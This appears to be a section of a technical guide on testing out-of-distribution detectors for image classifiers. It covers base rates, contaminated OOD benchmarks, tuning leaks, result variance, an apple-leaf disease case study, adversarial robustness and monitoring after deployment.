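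Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect outside image recognition. They used sudden price moves to detect economic announcements, ran the same detector on three sets of candidate dates, and checked its detections against official records. The share of detections that were false was zero when every candidate date had a real announcement, 9.0% when 82% did, and 81.7% when about 10% did. Someone who averaged the results from the first two sets would have expected 95.5% of detections in the third to be correct, but only 18.3% were.

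The base rate also affects which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares two detectors of AI-generated images, the first with a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high as the second's. It calculates that if 1% of images are synthetic, only 13% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the second's.

### What the test set should contain

An average over a few convenient datasets can hide the failure that matters most in use. It is better to collect several groups of test inputs and report each one separately. For a classifier of apple-leaf diseases, they might be:

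| Group | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Far OOD | Photographs of cars | Flag |
| Near OOD | Leaves of other fruit trees | Flag |
| Adjacent OOD | An apple disease left out of training | Flag |
| Another domain | Microscope slides, or blank frames from a broken camera | Flag |
| Ambiguous ID | A leaf with early, faint signs of a known disease | Decide in advance, and report separately |
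| Known classes, changed appearance | Wet leaves, evening light, a new phone | Usually accept |

Blank frames are worth including in the test, even if they seem easy. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested ImageNet detectors on simple synthetic images of this kind, and surprisingly many performed poorly, particularly some that did well on natural photographs.

Ambiguous images deserve their own group because benchmarks tend to leave them out. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling effort had not assigned to any class. They kept 655 mislabelled images, found that 962 others showed a known class, and excluded the remaining 980 because they couldn't decide on them. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a deployed system will receive such images.

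The choice of unfamiliar images can change FPR95 almost fourfold. For one large transformer, the best FPR95 was 16.9% on Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein's NINCO dataset and 65.0% on the 655 mislabelled images.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

Bitterwolf and colleagues created NINCO because many of the older test sets for ImageNet mistakenly included objects from known classes. They checked 400 random images from each of the common sets and counted those that showed such an object, ignoring unclear cases.

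| Supposedly OOD test set | Images with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these overlaps come from the class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others are accidental, such as an aeroplane in a picture labelled "sky".

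When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the test counts it as an error. If 57% of the images in a test set are actually familiar, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images will have a measured FPR95 of about 54%. These mislabelled images also favour weaker networks. In one picture of a flying fox, a transformer recognised the oranges in the background and accepted the image, which counted against it. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it got credit for flagging the image.

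Removing the familiar images from the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. The contamination had therefore inflated both figures and distorted the comparison between the two scores. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked all 5,879 images by hand. A team building its own test set can at least check a few hundred images from each source, starting with those the detector accepts most confidently.

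The calibration images can also be wrong. The 655 images are about 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. They should make little difference to a threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs, but much more to one meant to flag only 1%.

### Other leaks

Developers can also leak information by tuning on the test outliers. Many scores have settings, such as the clipping level in ReAct, and researchers often choose them with a separate set of OOD images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) that the choice of tuning set changes FPR95 enough to alter the ranking of detectors. If the tuning images come from the test set, or from the same source, the result will overstate how well the detector performs in use.

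An alternative way to choose the settings uses only the training data. It holds out some classes at random, trains a classifier on the others, and searches for settings that separate the held-out classes from the rest. After repeating this with several random choices of classes, it applies the settings that worked best on average to the classifier trained on all classes.

Tuning on held-out classes instead of random noise made the most difference for scores with several settings. VRA, which is related to ReAct and has three settings, had an AUROC of 71.8% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when tuned on noise and 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. ReAct, which has one setting, had 85.8% and 86.4%. But on an ImageNet ResNet-50 tested against Textures, VRA did better with noise (96.0%) than with held-out classes (92.8%). Tuning on held-out classes also requires training many extra networks.

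The class meant to be unfamiliar in a test can also leak into the training data. Balachandran found an AUROC of 32.6% with memos as the unfamiliar class, but memos were in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector. Removing them from both and retraining raised the AUROC to 91.1%. A sign of such a leak is that a linear classifier given labels separates the supposedly new class almost perfectly while every ordinary detector stays below 65%. Checking for this pattern caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean tests.

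Overlap between pretraining data and test images, which cast doubt on several earlier results, is harder to check, and *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that it affects many existing benchmarks. Recent private images from the intended site are therefore a more useful test than another public benchmark.

### How much the result could vary

With n unfamiliar test images and a true FPR95 of p, the standard error of the measured value is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is at most 1/(2√n). For the 655 images in the Rozumnyi set, that is at most 2 percentage points. For 100 images it can be 5 points, so if the measured value is 30%, the true value could be 20% or 40%.

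This only accounts for chance variation in which images were in the test. Retraining the same network from a different random start also changes the result. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet for each of two architectures, and found large differences in detection between otherwise identical networks.

Results also vary with the choice of held-out classes. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) repeated such tests 1,000 times per dataset and found that with the usual five repetitions, chance largely determined which of three competing methods performed best. A useful report therefore gives the result for every held-out class, with the range over several training runs. The worst class's result may matter more than the average, particularly if that class resembles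 inputs the system is likely to receive.

### Apple leaves: a worked case

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested detectors on a realistic problem of moderate size. The ID data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves in five classes: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. Shah used 8,527 for training, 2,508 for validation, 3,135 for testing and the rest as unlabelled data. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar test images showed cars, textures and flowers, and the training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O.

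The table gives percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over the five classes.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 100.0 |
| Post-hoc energy | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 | 99.6 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| WOODS | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 84.7 |
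| Outlier exposure | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 84.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 21.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 |

WOODS learns from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, like those a deployed system might collect. It was difficult to train, and validation accuracy fell by 20% with the first settings.

Shah describes post-hoc energy as a meaningful improvement over MSP, but the figures show almost no improvement, and energy is slightly worse on flowers. Energy fine-tuning is much better, and Shah calls it the strongest practical method. Training with an extra outlier class works better still. Shah treats this only as an upper bound because it uses labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images and also treated them as known outliers. On these results, the extra class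 is the best method to try first.

Some of the choices depended on OOD validation data. For energy fine-tuning, Shah set the two margins at the median energies of the ID validation images and of 400 further ImageNet-O images. This is a sensible way to adapt the margins to a new network without using the test sets, but it requires suitable outliers, and the second margin would change with different ones. Shah used the same 400 images to validate the extra class.

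The test also leaves out the hardest case, which is detecting a new apple disease. It uses images of cars, textures and flowers, so a detector could do well just by recognising that an image isn't an apple leaf. Shah removed rarer classes and leaves with several diseases from the original collection to simplify the problem. The rarer classes could have served as an adjacent test, and the leaves with several diseases as ambiguous inputs.

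Changing the score might have achieved much of the gain without using any outliers. Nearest-neighbour distance in the original classifier's features had an AUROC of 81% on flowers. After energy fine-tuning it reached 98%, higher than the energy score's AUROC. This fits the earlier results on single-domain data, where features often kept information that the logits had lost.

Shah's figures should be read with some caution. The AUROC of MSP on flowers is 41.5% in the results table but 58% in the discussion. The two add up to almost 100%, so one may have the score's direction reversed. Shah also doesn't state whether ID or OOD images count as positive for FPR95, or report how much the results vary between training runs.

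### Deliberate evasion

Testing on ordinary images doesn't show how well a detector will work when someone is trying to fool it. *RODEO* (2025) measured this for one-class detectors on eleven datasets, using pixel changes too small to alter what an image shows. The average AUROC of CSI fell from 84.2% to 1.0%, which means that under attack it ranked nearly every pair of normal and abnormal images the wrong way round. Defences help but can still leave a detector unusable. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), a defence raised the AUROC of MSP under attack from 5.7% to 37.5%, which is still worse than guessing. AUROC can also understate the damage. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a stronger attack doubled its own detector's FPR95 while AUROC fell by only 6.7%. A system that people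 have a motive to evade needs robustness tests by specialists and safeguards besides the detector.

### After the system goes into use

The simplest quantity to monitor is the share of inputs flagged each day, overall and for each predicted class. In the base-rate example, that share is 5.6%. If OOD inputs rose from 1% to 5% of all inputs, the share flagged would rise to 8.1%. A new camera or a change in the mix of classes could also raise it, so a rise is only a reason to look at the flagged images.

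The flagged share is also a poor estimate of how many inputs are OOD. A share of 5.6% could result from 1% OOD inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, or from no OOD inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. A calibration set of 1,000 images is too small to distinguish these cases.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of accepted inputs, because missed OOD inputs raise no alarm. In the example, 33 of the 9,438 accepted inputs are OOD, so a sample of 300 would contain about one. Estimating the number of missed inputs reliably requires a large sample, or one that favours inputs just below the threshold.

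Delay also matters when a detector monitors a continuous stream of observations, such as a robot's. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) found that a detector can separate normal from abnormal moments well even though its score crosses the calibrated threshold too late. Tests for such systems should measure the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm.

The response to an alarm depends on the application. A phone app can ask for another photograph, and a clinic can send the image to a specialist. In *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), the alarm switches a controller to a more conservative mode. When people review the alarms, the threshold must keep the number of alarms within what they have time to check. At two minutes each, 562 alarms would take almost 19 hours.

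A classifier can still mislabel an input that the detector accepts. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector and found that it let through the classifier's errors on familiar inputs. The detector also rejected many correct predictions on images that differed from the training data only in appearance. A safety case therefore needs the classifier's error rate on accepted inputs as well as the detector's performance figures.

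Reviewed images can help train the next version, but the old threshold can't be reused. Retraining changes the energies, and Krumpl and colleagues found that it can also change which score works best. Each new version needs to be recalibrated and put through the full set of tests.

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Too many familiar inputs flagged from the first day | Calibration on training images, too few calibration images, or different image processing in use |
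| False alarms concentrated in a few classes | One threshold for classes with very different scores |
| Alarm rate rises over time | New equipment or conditions, a different mix of classes, or more OOD inputs |
| Good benchmark results, but most alarms are false | OOD inputs are rare in use |
| AUROC far below 50% | Reversed score, or a trained class labelled as OOD |
| Far OOD detected well, held-out classes missed | Features that don't separate the new classes from the known ones |
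| Images from another domain accepted | Single-domain training data; try feature distances or a domain filter |
| A strong classifier seems to accept many OOD images | Known objects in the OOD test images |
| Much worse in use than in testing | Settings tuned on the test outliers, or training outliers too similar to them |
| Detection changes after retraining | Old threshold, or a score that doesn't suit the new training method |
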